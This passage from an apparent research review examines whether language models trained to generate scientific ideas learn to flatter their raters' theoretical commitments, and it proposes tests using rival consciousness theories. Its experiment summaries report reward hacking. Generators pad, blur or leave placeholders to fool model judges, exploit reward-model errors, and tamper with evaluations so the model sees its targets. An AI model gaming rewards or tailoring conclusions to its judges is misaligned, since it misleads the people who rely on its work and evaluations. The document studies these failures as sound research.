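If this equals 57%, q is about 68%, so a judge that always picked the majority view would match an individual expert only about 68% of the time. The best model scored higher, possibly because the two measures treat ties differently. Even so, a model that scores in the 60s may have captured much of what the experts have in common.

A model judge like this is cheaper for a developer than a panel of experts and more consistent, but not necessarily more neutral. If the experts share a commitment, a judge that predicts their majority view will tend to reproduce that commitment.

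## Experiments that trained generators on ratings

A generator trained on expert ratings may learn only some of what the experts like, or learn something they never meant to reward. TIGER, in which Gu and colleagues trained a separate generator for each rater, comes closest to a direct test. Other groups have trained generators on citations, criteria drawn from published papers, or the verdicts of model judges, but their work is more relevant to the pool-wide form of idea-level sycophancy.

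### A generator for each rater

Gu and colleagues took 400 requests that people had submitted to a service called Hypogenic AI and had five language models each write one idea per request. Two PhD researchers and three other language models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) rated all 2,000 ideas. The PhD researchers scored how much they liked each idea, from −2 to 2. The model raters gave each idea seven scores for qualities such as novelty, plausibility and excitement, which were then added up.

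Each set of ratings trained a reward model, which in turn trained a small generator, Qwen3-8B. The generator wrote eight ideas for each request, and each idea received the reward

R = s_taste − p_faith − p_nov − p_feas − p_sig − p_coh − p_fmt − p_len.

The taste term, s_taste, is the score the reward model predicts for the idea after another model has rewritten it in plain language. The next five terms penalise an idea for misrepresenting the literature or inventing results, repackaging earlier work, being hard to carry out or evaluate, having little value, and being incoherent. A separate model, the quality judge, gives each idea 0 to 4 marks on each of these five criteria, and the penalty is a quarter of a point for each mark short of 4. The last two terms penalise the wrong format and excessive length.

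The penalties reduce the reward for weak ideas, but a rater's preference can outweigh them. If a PhD researcher rated congruent ideas half a point higher than others, a congruent idea could lose two marks for feasibility and still tie with an incongruent one. If the two ideas were equally good, the congruent one would earn more. Training could also push the generator hard towards congruent ideas, because Gu and colleagues set the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model to zero.

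### What the reward models learned

To see whether the reward models had learned individual preferences, Gu and colleagues tested each one on every rater's scores for 80 requests it had not trained on. The table shows how often each reward model ranked two ideas in the same order as the rater, excluding ties.

| Rater to predict | Trained on Terra | Trained on Gemini | Trained on Haiku | Trained on PhD 1 | Trained on PhD 2 |
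|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra | **77.4%** | 76.0% | 76.8% | 67.3% | 59.9% |
| Gemini | 83.6% | **91.9%** | 91.3% | 71.1% | 60.3% |
| Haiku | 82.7% | 90.7% | **91.7%** | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| PhD 1 | 67.1% | 60.5% | 54.4% | **76.6%** | 74.7% |
| PhD 2 | 62.0% | 53.0% | 45.8% | 74.6% | **80.0%** |

The matched reward model did best for all five raters, but often by very little. Haiku's ratings predicted Gemini's preferences almost as well as Gemini's own did. The researchers used these same 80 requests to decide which version of each reward model to keep, which may have given the matched models a small advantage. But the reward models matched to Gemini and Haiku beat the Terra-trained one by 8 to 9 points, which is too much to be explained by the choice of requests.

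A reward model trained on either PhD researcher's preferences predicted the other's about 75% of the time, so a generator trained on one of them would learn many preferences that both hold. These could be shared commitments or a shared ability to recognise a clear and workable idea.

Model raters were a poor substitute for the PhD researchers. The Haiku-trained reward model predicted PhD 2's preferences slightly worse than chance. This may be partly because the model raters followed different scoring instructions and their reward models were also given a literature review.

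### Which generators the raters preferred

Gu and colleagues next asked each rater to choose between ideas from the matched generator and ideas from GPT-4.1, a larger general-purpose model. PhD 1 preferred the matched generator in 19 of 30 pairs, and PhD 2 in 17 of 30. Neither result differs reliably from chance, nor does the pooled result of 36 of 60. If the raters had no preference, a split at least as uneven as PhD 1's would occur 20% of the time, and one at least as uneven as PhD 2's 58% of the time (two-sided exact test).

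Gemini chose its matched generator in 52 of 76 pairs, which is clearly better than chance. The results for Terra (46 of 76) and Haiku (43 of 76) are less certain. Even a decisive win over GPT-4.1 would not show that a generator's ideas were tailored to its rater, because a generator with better ideas in general would also win.

A better test compares the trained generators with each other. For 30 requests, each model rater chose between an idea from its matched generator and one from an off-target generator. The table shows how many times each rater chose the off-target generator's idea.

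| Rater | Terra's generator | Gemini's generator | Haiku's generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terra | – | 11 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| Gemini | 1 of 30 | – | 11 of 30 |
| Haiku | 10 of 30 | 11 of 30 | – |

The off-target generators won between 3.3% and 36.7% of the time, and 52 of 180 comparisons overall. Only two of the six results differ reliably from chance on their own, but the results can also be combined for each pair of raters. Gemini preferred its own generator to Terra's 29 times out of 30, while Terra preferred its own to Gemini's 19 times out of 30. If the two raters had the same preferences and one generator were better, both would have favoured it, and their matched generators would have won about 30 of the 60 comparisons. They won 48. The total was 42 for Terra and Haiku, and a borderline 38 for Gemini and Haiku, whose reward models were nearly interchangeable.

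This is good evidence that training can fit a generator to one rater's preferences, at least when the rater is a language model. The PhD researchers did not take part in this comparison, so there is no equivalent evidence for human raters. The raters read plain-language rewrites of the ideas, which makes persuasive wording a less likely explanation.

It's unclear what the preferences were about. Gu and colleagues did not classify the ideas by theory or test whether they were true. They give one example of how an idea changed, for a request about environments for teaching language models to use tools. Before training, the generator proposed a framework for creating more varied environments. The Haiku-matched generator instead proposed a controlled comparison of two existing kinds of environment. A preference for comparisons over new systems could be a methodological commitment. But the quality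 judge also rewards comparisons that can separate rival explanations, so the change may not have come from Haiku's preferences.

The experiment is also a weak test of the effect of raters' theoretical commitments. The same two PhD researchers rated ideas for requests ranging from language systems to economics and the life sciences, and they probably had no school of thought to defend on unfamiliar subjects. Raters from rival schools in a single field might have shown larger differences.

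### What rewriting and quality checks can remove

To find out which parts of the reward mattered, the researchers trained three more generators for Terra, each with one part of the reward removed. Terra then compared their ideas with those of the generator trained on the full reward.

| Component removed | Terra preferred the full version |
|---|---|
| Quality judge | 69 of 76 |
| Reward model | 51 of 76 |
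| Plain-language rewriting | 45 of 76 |

The generator without a quality judge was trained mainly to score well on a reward model that predicted Terra's preferences, yet Terra rejected its ideas 91% of the time. It had presumably learned to produce ideas that the reward model scored highly but Terra disliked. This complicates the formal argument, which assumes that the reward model captures what raters reward. Under strong optimisation, a generator may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes before its ideas come to reflect much of the rater's commitments.

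Removing the reward model hurt the results less than removing the quality judge did. Much of what Terra favored in the finished ideas was apparently general quality that any competent judge might have rewarded. The result for rewriting could be due to chance. Terra was the only judge in these comparisons, so they don't show how much each component matters to a human rater.

Rewriting and the quality judge address different faults. The rewriting model removes hype and unsupported certainty, but it is instructed to preserve the scientific content, so it doesn't change whether an idea is congruent.

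The quality judge can catch invented findings, repackaged work and experiments that could not support their own conclusions. Its feasibility score also depends partly on whether a study of causes could distinguish the proposed explanation from a plausible alternative. This might remove some experiments that fit a rater's theory and its rivals equally well. But the judge scores one idea at a time, so it cannot detect when eight good ideas all assume the same theory. It is also a language model, and any theoretical leaning it has would affect all five generators. Neither component resembles the agreement penalty in the formal argument, which would require a way to detect congruence.

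### The case for tailored ideas

Gu and colleagues regard tailoring as the purpose of the system. They argue that there is no single definition of a good research idea, and that a general-purpose model's judgement should not replace that of the person who will assess and pursue the work. In a pilot study, two PhD students differed considerably in how much they agreed with model judges. Researchers can also run a small tailored generator on their own hardware, which keeps unpublished ideas private.

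There is a reasonable case for tailoring ideas to individual researchers, since they differ in their skills, equipment and interests. But the PhD researchers gave each idea a single score for how much they liked it. Someone might like an idea because it suits their laboratory or because it assumes a theory they already believe, and the score used to train the reward model doesn't show which reason applied. Asking separately about interest and probability, as Bao and colleagues did in their survey, would at least let a developer tailor the topic without also rewarding agreement.

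### Training on what a community cites

A generator can also learn from the ratings of a whole research community. Tong and colleagues used citations as ratings, reasoning that researchers cite work they find worth building on. From 2.1 million papers published up to 2024, they assembled 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics. The papers in each pair were in the same narrow field and published around the same time, and one led the other by at least eight citations and at least 30%.

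Scientific Judges are language models trained to predict which of two papers was cited more, using their titles and abstracts. The best one was right 82.7% of the time, up from 69.7% before training. It also did well on tests that did not involve citations. In pairs of papers from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, it chose the one with the higher review scores 88.5% of the time.

They then used a smaller judge, which was 77.3% accurate, to train generators they call Scientific Thinkers. Each generator read a highly cited paper and wrote eight follow-up ideas. The judge compared all 28 pairs of ideas, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won.

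Three other language models then decided by majority vote whether the trained or untrained generator had the better idea. The larger trained generator won 81.5% of the time on papers from the training period and 83.0% on later ones. The smaller one won 76.5% and 76.0%. Like the judge used in training, these evaluators were asked which idea would receive more citations. Tong and colleagues did not carry out any of the ideas, and they acknowledge that their evaluation may not reflect the ideas' real potential.

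A control experiment suggests that most of the improvement did not depend on citation data. The researchers trained the larger generator with a judge that was an ordinary language model, which assessed what scientists would cite without having learned from citation data. The generator still won 73.0% of comparisons on papers from the training period and 70.5% on later ones. Learning from real citations added 8.5 and 12.5 points, respectively.

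Citations could teach a generator the pool-wide form of sycophancy. Suppose two equally good papers come from rival schools in the same field, and one school has three times as many members as the other. If scientists mostly cite their own school, the papers might receive 30 and 10 citations. This pair would meet both requirements for the training data, and the judge would learn to prefer the larger school's paper. Matching papers by field and date would not prevent this, because the rival schools work in the same field at the same time.

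Tong and colleagues also tested the judge on 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist. One person's papers often share a theoretical outlook, so membership of a large school of thought should be less helpful in predicting which paper was cited more. Citation training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points on these pairs and on another set matched closely by topic, compared with 13 to 19 points on the main test. The judge had therefore probably learned more than which school is popular, though it could have learned that as well.

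In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) object that Tong and colleagues compared papers with different research goals. A judge trained on such comparisons may respond to popular topics or to how a paper phrases its results. Their own reward model takes a research goal and an idea for achieving it, and predicts which of five levels of citations per year the idea will reach. It chose the right level 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.

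They then trained a generator by comparing its ideas only with others for the same goal, which cancels any extra reward from the goal's popularity. This removes one of the faults that resemble idea-level sycophancy. The generator could still learn idea-level sycophancy itself, because a preference for one theory's way of reaching the goal would not cancel.

Training on rewards raised the share of ideas judged impactful from 30.66% to 51.66%. A version trained only to imitate the ideas in published papers scored 26.61%, slightly below the untrained model. The generator evidently learned something from the rewards that it did not learn from imitation, but Kale and colleagues did not examine whether this included a change in the theories behind its ideas.

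### Learning from reviews and published papers

Peer reviews record experts' opinions more directly. *AlphaResearch* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model on 24,445 ICLR review records to predict a submission's average rating from its abstract. The model correctly predicted whether the rating was above 5.5 for 72% of 100 later submissions, compared with 65% for human annotators.

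The researchers used the rating predictor to filter the ideas of an agent that searches for better algorithms, not to train a generator. It discarded ideas with low predicted ratings before the agent spent time programming them. In one test, which involved packing circles into a square, it discarded 151 ideas. When the researchers checked these, 108 failed to run and 43 worked.

Yu and colleagues count this as 71.5% accuracy, but that figure covers only the rejected ideas. The paper also reports a 28.9% success rate for ideas on this problem. If that rate is for the ideas that passed the filter, they were about as likely to work as the rejected ones, 28% of which worked. Yu and colleagues warn that review scores don't necessarily measure how useful an idea is. In their system, at least, the ideas that passed still had to produce a working program, so the reviewers' preferences alone did not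 determine which ideas succeeded.

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, rewarded a generator for meeting specific criteria instead of for overall ratings. They used a language model to extract a research goal from each published paper, along with ten criteria that a good plan should meet. A frozen copy of the untrained generator then graded new plans, and the reward was the share of criteria that a plan satisfied without violating general requirements such as being specific and cost-efficient.

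To test the trained generator, 25 machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 goals, but nobody carried out the plans. The experts preferred the trained generator's plans in 70% of comparisons, and the average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. They thought its plans were sounder and more likely to lead to good results, but found them clearer to carry out only 43.7% of the time and more feasible only 36.4% of the time.

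The criteria could themselves favor particular approaches. In one example, the goal is to improve the instructions that language models read before using software tools. Some criteria restate parts of the goal, but one requires trial and error that imitates how people learn to use tools. That was presumably how the original researchers solved the problem, and a plan that solved it differently would lose a mark. Criteria drawn from published papers could therefore reward a field's dominant approach, even though no rater expressed an opinion about the plan.

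The experts judged 84% of the criteria to be necessary for a good plan, so this may not happen often in machine learning. Training on medical papers also improved machine learning plans by 15%, according to model graders. The generator must have learned some general habits of good planning, since medical theories would have been little help with machine learning.

### How generators exploit model judges

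In the same experiment, the grader's scores kept rising after about 120 training steps, but scores from Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model not used in training, stopped rising with them. Later plans contained more unnecessary detail, which may have led the weaker grader to overrate them. Goel and colleagues therefore used the generator from step 100.

*Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) describes more blatant exploitation. The generator received a research question from a published machine-learning paper, and a model judge rewarded the generator if its idea matched the paper's central method. The generator learned to write very long ideas, vague ideas that could match almost anything, and ideas full of irrelevant specifics. It also learned to leave a placeholder in place of the answer. The judge, which was given the paper's abstract, filled in the missing idea while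 reasoning and then rewarded the generator for it.

The researchers tried more than 50 sets of instructions for the judge, testing them on 177 examples labelled by seven experts. A single judge's matches were correct 85% of the time. In the final design, two copies of a model debate the idea and a third decides whether it matches. This panel made no false matches on the test examples, but it found only 30% of the real matches. It may make some false matches on new examples, since the researchers had used the same test examples to refine the design.

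Experts then rated ideas for 30 open research questions on a scale from 1 to 5. The trained generator, choosing the best of ten attempts, scored 3.43 for novelty and 3.38 for effectiveness, compared with 2.83 and 2.93 for the untrained model. Its feasibility score was slightly lower, at 3.13 against 3.29.

Debate seems useful against tricks that a careful reader would recognise. It is less likely to help with commitments that all the debaters share, and here the debaters were all copies of one model. The reward also counts only the published method as correct, so a good idea from a rival school would get no reward. Salimi and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem when they warn that their reward may favour ideas that resemble well-known literature.

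Idea-level sycophancy would be harder to find than placeholders and padding. Researchers noticed those flaws because the output looked wrong, but a hypothesis that fits the raters' existing beliefs can be clear, specific and well argued. The experts who label examples for a judge might also mark such a hypothesis as good because they share its assumptions.

Optimisation pressure in these experiments was often high. Like Gu and colleagues, both Goel and colleagues and Salimi and colleagues trained without a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In one of Goel and colleagues' tests, removing this penalty raised the share of criteria satisfied from 23.3% to 29.7%. Developers therefore have a good reason to drop the penalty, even though it would limit sycophancy according to the formal argument.

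### Rewards from experiments

In some fields, generators can be trained on experimental results instead of rater approval. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that turns a generator's ideas into code and runs the experiments. One task was to improve a method for training a small model to solve mathematics problems, with the resulting accuracy as the reward. The other was to train a small language model as well as possible in 25 minutes. Raters' opinions of the ideas did not affect the reward in either task.

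Reinforcement learning raised the average result but not the best one. The generator settled on a few simple ideas that were easy to implement, and its reasoning became shorter. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which reports this kind of training in more detail, explains that ideas whose code failed received a reward of zero. This discouraged ambitious ideas with a high risk of failure.

An evolutionary search with the same kind of feedback did better. It left the generators unchanged, showed them earlier ideas and results, and prompted them to improve the successful ideas and propose completely new ones. In ten rounds or fewer, it raised accuracy on the mathematics task from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the best solution from a class of graduate students. On the other task, it cut the time to reach a target from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, though the human record was 2.1 minutes.

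Generators can also exploit experimental rewards. During development, they changed the language model several times so that it could see the words it was supposed to predict, and the researchers had to redesign the evaluation to prevent this. People also still choose what to measure. A 25-minute limit favours methods that work quickly, and a laboratory that chose a measure of consciousness based on its own theory could build that theory's assumptions into the experiment.

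The loss of variety in Si and colleagues' experiment shows that a generator can converge on a few kinds of idea even when no rater is involved. A narrower range of hypotheses after training on ratings would therefore demonstrate sycophancy only if the hypotheses had converged towards the raters' commitments, and towards different commitments when the raters were different.

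## How the effect could be detected

Four tests could distinguish idea-level sycophancy from other reasons a generator's ideas might narrow or drift. Researchers have so far run only parts of each test.

| Test | What changes | What to measure | Run so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater swap | Whose ratings train the generator | Share of new ideas that fit each theory | With model raters, without sorting ideas by theory |
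| Cue swap | The description of who will judge | Shift in that share | With opinions and policies, not hypotheses |
| Reward-model audit | The theory in otherwise matched hypotheses | Gap in predicted reward | For style and flattery, not theories |
| Outcome check | Nothing, but results arrive later | Approval compared with success | For machine-learning methods, not rival schools |

### Swapping the raters

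The most direct test is to train two identical generators on the same ideas, one with ratings from supporters of a theory and the other with ratings from supporters of a rival theory. Both then receive the same new, neutral requests, and coders who don't know which generator wrote each idea identify the theory behind it. If the claim is right, each generator will favour its own raters' theory. If both generators produce similar shares of ideas based on each theory, that would count against the claim in that field, provided the experiment was large enough to reveal a difference.

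This design can also reveal errors without a baseline for how often good hypotheses should fit IIT. Suppose 60% of the IIT-trained generator's proposals fit IIT, compared with 40% of the GNWT-trained generator's. Whatever share the combined evidence warrants, the two generators' errors must add up to at least 20 percentage points. The result would not show which generator was wrong, and the test would not detect sycophancy toward commitments that both camps share.

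Gu and colleagues ran part of this test by having model raters compare matched and off-target generators. A full version needs human raters who have declared opposing commitments, and they could be recruited from consciousness research.

### Recruiting the two camps

*A survey of views about infant consciousness* (Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, 2026) asked people at the field's main 2025 conference which theories they found most promising. Of the 153 respondents, 70 chose GNWT and 40 chose IIT. Respondents could choose several theories, so these groups can overlap. If the two choices were independent, about 18 people would have chosen both, and about 22 would have chosen IIT but not GNWT.

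Finding a theory promising is also weaker than being committed to it, so each rater should write down how likely they think each theory is to be right before seeing any ideas. Public statements can help with recruitment but may mislead. For example, *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (2025) argues that IIT's core claims are untestable even in principle, but someone who signed it does not necessarily support GNWT.

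Sceptics of both theories could form a comparison group. *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?* (Highfield, 2026) describes a recent paper by two senior researchers, Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen, who doubt that such theories have been useful. Training a generator on ratings from people like them would help show whether one camp's ratings had more effect than the other's.

Rating the ideas would take a lot of work. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025), experts took 9.1 minutes per judgement to decide which of two methods would work better. At that speed, rating 2,000 ideas, as each of Gu and colleagues' raters did, would take each camp about 300 hours, or 15 hours per person if 20 people split the work.

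Model raters would be much cheaper than human raters, but they may have different preferences. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compared machine-written research questions with questions drawn from published papers. Model judges preferred the machine-written questions, while human experts preferred those from the papers. Model raters told to support IIT or GNWT could still be useful in a pilot.

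Both arms should start from the same base models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama and Gemma, two families of open models, differed in the values they favoured, even when the researchers controlled the source and amount of training data. If each camp's reward model had a different base, a difference caused by the bases could be mistaken for an effect of the raters.

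### Classifying the theory behind an idea

The coders need a coding key that proponents of both theories accept. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) is a good starting point. It describes a planned experiment on macaques and mice, for which proponents of each theory have committed to predictions about three questions.

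| Question | Fits GNWT | Fits IIT |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain represent conscious content? | Prefrontal and parietal cortex | Posterior cortex, including sensory areas |
| When? | A brief burst when the experience starts | Steadily, for as long as the experience lasts |
| Which connections matter? | Long-range synchrony between distant areas | Short-range synchrony within posterior cortex |

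The coders and both camps should agree on the key before training starts, because predictions change. For example, Ferrante and colleagues tested GNWT by looking for a second prefrontal burst. Gibbons and colleagues no longer count that burst as a direct prediction of the theory, since it should occur only if the subject notices that the picture has disappeared.

The key also needs categories for other theories. Gibbons and colleagues note that higher-order theories also give the prefrontal cortex an important role, so a proposal about that region doesn't necessarily support GNWT. Some proposals will test the two theories against each other, and coders should count these separately because a sycophantic generator might avoid them.

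A proposal can favour a theory through its methods without mentioning the theory. In *The Consciousness Theories Studies (ConTraSt) database*, Yaron, Melloni and colleagues (2021) analysed 412 experiments whose researchers had interpreted them in light of at least one of four leading theories of consciousness. They could predict which theory an experiment would support from its methods alone. Coders could therefore record each proposal's methods and use this database to estimate which theory those methods tend to favour.

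Language models might do some of the coding. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) used GPT-5.4-mini to label ideas by seven kinds of research opportunity and seven "method paradigms". The labels matched two human checkers' judgements well, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.84 for opportunities and 0.81 for methods. But the checkers were reviewing the model's labels, which may have made agreement more likely. The paradigms are types of contribution, such as a formal derivation or a new tool, so an IIT idea and a GNWT idea could receive the same label. The test would need to add a code for theory and compare the model's labels with those of people who label the ideas independently.

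The taxonomy would still be useful as a control. If both generators shifted towards formal derivations, for example, that would suggest a general effect of training on ratings. Chen, Zhao and Cohan measure such shifts with the total variation distance,

TVD = ½ × Σ |P(c) − Q(c)|,

where P(c) and Q(c) are the shares of ideas in category c from two sources. A distance of 0.2 means that a fifth of one source's ideas would have to change category to match the other's distribution.

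### How many ideas the test needs

Suppose one generator gives IIT 50% of its proposals and another gives it 60%. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of independent ideas needed from each generator is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, and the answer is about 385 ideas from each generator. That would be enough to compare one camp's generator with a neutral one. If the camps pulled in opposite directions, to 60% and 40%, comparing their generators directly would need only about 95 ideas from each.

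These figures assume that the ideas are independent, but several ideas for one request will often resemble each other. If there are m ideas per request and the correlation between their classifications is ρ, the required number increases by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With five ideas per request and a correlation of 0.2 between ideas from the same request, the required sample grows by a factor of 1.8. The test would then need 693 ideas from each generator instead of 385, spread over about 139 requests. Taking one idea from each of 385 requests would avoid this increase. Using the same requests for both generators would cancel some of the variation between topics.

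Compromise proposals could further increase the number of ideas the test needs. Chen, Zhao and Cohan found that language models justified 47% to 64% of their ideas by a need to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of ideas from published papers. In the dispute between IIT and GNWT, a generator might often propose to reconcile the two theories. If coders could assign only 60% of ideas to one theory, the test would need about 640 ideas per generator to obtain 385 usable ones.

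Comparing a large number of ideas can also give false confidence, because each generator has been through only one training run. A difference between two generators might come from random variation in training or from one unusually opinionated rater. It would be safer to divide each camp into four groups and train a generator for each group. If all four IIT-trained generators then leaned further towards IIT than all four GNWT-trained ones, luck would be an unlikely explanation, since a clean split in either direction has only a 2 in 70 probability by chance. With fewer raters in each group, each person would have to rate more ideas or the group would supply fewer ratings.

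The main confound is that the camps may differ in more than theory. IIT adherents might prefer mathematical proposals, for example, or have experience with different equipment. Researchers could match the camps by discipline and methods. They could also give both generators requests that the theories have little bearing on, such as how the brain controls finger movements. If the IIT-trained generator proposed more mathematical ideas there too, a general preference for mathematics would probably explain at least part of the difference.

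### Changing who will judge

An easier test keeps the generator fixed and changes only the description of the judges in the request. In one version, a panel of IIT researchers will judge the proposals. In the other, the panel is made up of GNWT researchers. The test measures the difference in the share of IIT ideas between the two versions.

A shift towards each panel would support the rater-specific form if it was larger after training on ratings than before. If the shift was just as large before that training, the generator probably learned it elsewhere. Finding no shift would be evidence against this kind of tailoring, but not against the pool-wide form.

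The closest experiments are those that gave chat models invented biographies and an MIT study in which students' conversations influenced policy suggestions. A similar experiment with hypotheses has been proposed but not run. It would be a sensible place to begin because it would need no new ratings if both the trained generator and the model before that training were available.

The main confound is that mentioning a theory may make a model more likely to write about it. In *Towards a Science of Evals for Sycophancy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, andrejfsantos (2025) measured a similar effect. A small model answered 75% of multiple-choice science questions correctly, but only 41% when the user suggested a wrong answer. The author then put the answer's label into irrelevant sentences, such as a description of a shop called "Answer A". After correcting for the disruption that any extra text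 causes, repeating the label alone reduced accuracy by 12 points, which left about 22 points of the original 34-point drop as the estimate of sycophancy.

This was a course project with one model, but the control is easy to copy. A third version of the request could say that an IIT conference recently took place in the same building, and a fourth could describe a panel of IIT researchers who will judge someone else's proposals. If either version produced as many IIT ideas as the real cue, the generator would not be responding specifically to who would judge its work.

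A generator might also reasonably treat the panel's description as a request for IIT ideas, so the prompt should ask for the most likely explanations, whichever theory they support. Even then, a shift would count as sycophancy under the definition in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) only if it made the reasoning worse or suppressed a needed correction. One check would be to give the same generator all the proposals without mentioning a panel and have it rank them by plausibility. If it ranked the ideas it had written for the IIT panel below the ones it had left out, then by its own estimate the shift had made its proposals less plausible.

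### Auditing the reward model

An auditor can test the reward model for a preference between theories before anyone trains a generator on it. The auditor would write pairs of hypotheses that differ in theory but match in topic, length, wording and supporting evidence, then compare their predicted rewards. For example, one hypothesis might say that an anaesthetic breaks up synchrony within the back of the cortex, and the other that the same drug breaks up synchrony between the back and the prefrontal cortex, with synchrony measured the same way in both.

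Exact matching is impossible, which is the main confound. One hypothesis may simply be better, or the base model may already have favoured its theory. Comparing two reward models, one trained on each camp's ratings, would remove much of this problem. Let a be the IIT version and b the GNWT version, and write r_I and r_G for the rewards from the IIT-trained and GNWT-trained models, adjusted to the same scale. The measure is

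D = [r_I(a) − r_I(b)] − [r_G(a) − r_G(b)].

If the IIT-trained model scores the IIT-leaning hypothesis in a pair higher by 0.5 and the GNWT-trained model scores it higher by 0.1, the difference between those margins, D, is 0.4. The shared preference of 0.1 might reflect better wording or real merit, but the other 0.4 depends on whose ratings the model learned from. A consistently positive D across many pairs would support the claim that models pick up raters' theoretical commitments from their ratings, while a value near zero would count against it.

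The auditor also needs to know how much scores change for trivial reasons. *DynaCF* (2026) measures this by keeping a rejected response fixed and rewriting the preferred one to neutralise features such as tone and formatting without changing its substance. It then records how much the reward gap changes and whether the preference reverses. A theory gap would be convincing only if it was larger than the gaps produced by rewording a single hypothesis.

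*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a similar audit, reports that preference models favoured length, structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy more than human judges did. Further training on contrasting examples reduced the problem with little loss of general ability. A developer could also train on pairs in which the weaker hypothesis is the one that fits the raters' theory, though someone would have to decide which hypothesis is weaker.

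Some audit methods could miss a school's commitments. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes one that generates possible reasons for a reward model's preferences and tests them by editing the responses. It keeps a reason as a possible bias only where the reward model disagrees with human preferences. If those preferences came from the same school as the training ratings, the method would discard the bias it was meant to detect. The people who supply the preferences should therefore include members of the rival school.

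Wen and colleagues built a system that predicts which of two machine-learning methods will perform better on a set of benchmarks. When they added the names of famous laboratories, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to descriptions of losing ideas, the system remained accurate. An auditor could similarly add "as integrated information theory predicts" to an otherwise unchanged hypothesis, which would separate the effect of a theory's name from the effect of its content.

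They also looked for biases that nobody had thought of. A language model compared small groups of ideas that the system had preferred or rejected and suggested how the preferred and rejected ideas differed. After filtering, 289 suggestions remained. The system was right 81.3% of the time when the suggested feature was more prominent in the winning idea, and 68.5% when it was not. The researchers flagged 34 features for which accuracy in the latter case fell below 62%, including a preference for more specialised ideas.

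This system learned from experimental results, so its resistance to famous names is weak evidence about models trained on approval. Running the same tests on a reward model trained on experts' ratings would be more informative. Even a clear bias would show only what the reward model scores highly, and a generator might find other ways to score well.

### Waiting for the results

Researchers cannot tell from the tests so far whether a camp's preferences were justified. To find out, they need questions whose answers appeared after the generator's training data ended, and raters who judged the ideas without knowing those answers.

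A fair test for bias towards congruent ideas compares each group's predicted success rate with its actual success rate. Suppose raters give congruent ideas an average 50% chance and 30% succeed, while they give incongruent ideas 20% and 10% succeed. They overestimate congruent ideas by 20 points and incongruent ones by 10, so the results don't support 10 points of the advantage they give congruent ideas. Equal overestimates would count against the claim that these raters unduly favour congruent ideas. Comparing only the marks of successful ideas from each group would be a mistake. If congruent ideas really do succeed more often, a sensible rater who can't tell in advance which ones will succeed will give all of them higher marks, including the failures.

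This measure would also account for real differences in quality. *IdeaTaste* (2026) reports that machine proposals tend to be weaker when they depart from human research, so some incongruent ideas may deserve their low marks.

Wen and colleagues ran a version of this comparison in machine learning, though not between rival schools. Groups of five experts predicted the winner in 45 pairs of methods, and their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the trained system. The experts were often wrong when the more mathematically complex idea had failed. This suggests they overrated complexity, an error similar in form to overrating congruent ideas. The result would bear more directly on the claim if the experts belonged to a school that prized mathematical methods.

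The main confound is that scientists choose which ideas to test. If they test most congruent ideas but only the best incongruent ones, the incongruent ideas will succeed unusually often and the raters will look more biased than they are. Choosing ideas at random would solve this but would take a lot of work. To distinguish success rates of 30% and 20% among ideas with the same rating, researchers would need about 290 ideas in each group. The unpublished language-technology ideas that Wen and colleagues used took an average of 103.4 hours each to carry out. At that rate, 580 ideas would take about 60,000 hours, or roughly 30 years of work for one person.

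This test is particularly hard to run in consciousness research. In *Methodological issues in consciousness research*, Kirkeby-Hinrup, Stephens and colleagues (2025) examined some of the field's most widely debated findings and concluded that these had done little to advance the debates between theories. Specific predictions are more promising. For example, Gibbons and colleagues plan to silence the prefrontal cortex in mice and measure how well they can still decode the stimulus from activity elsewhere in the brain. Raters could record their predictions before the results appear.

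Even these results might not favour one side, because both theories could pass. GNWT passes if silencing the prefrontal cortex makes the stimulus harder to read from the parietal cortex. IIT passes if the parietal and sensory areas still carry the information above chance. The experiment also offers only a handful of predictions, far fewer than the 580 ideas in the example. Machine learning would supply results faster, although its schools of thought may be harder to define.

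### Mixed panels

Researchers could train a generator on a panel with raters from both camps and compare it with the generators trained on each camp alone. If its share of IIT ideas fell between those of the other two, that would be further evidence that the raters caused the difference. A developer could then use the mixed panel to reduce a generator's lean toward one camp.

Choosing raters at random would not guarantee balance. In the conference survey, GNWT received 70 of the 110 votes for these two theories, or 64%. A developer could recruit more IIT adherents or give their ratings more weight. Weighting costs less than recruiting but makes the result depend heavily on a few raters.

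How developers combine the ratings also affects which ideas score highest. Suppose IIT adherents give an IIT idea 8 out of 10 and GNWT adherents give it 4, while both give a compromise idea 6. Both ideas average 6, but if the developer requires approval from both camps and uses the lower score, the compromise wins by 6 to 4. That rule would prevent one camp's enthusiasm from giving an idea a high score, but it could also discard each school's boldest ideas. Language models already often propose connecting separate lines of work, and the rule might make that problem worse.

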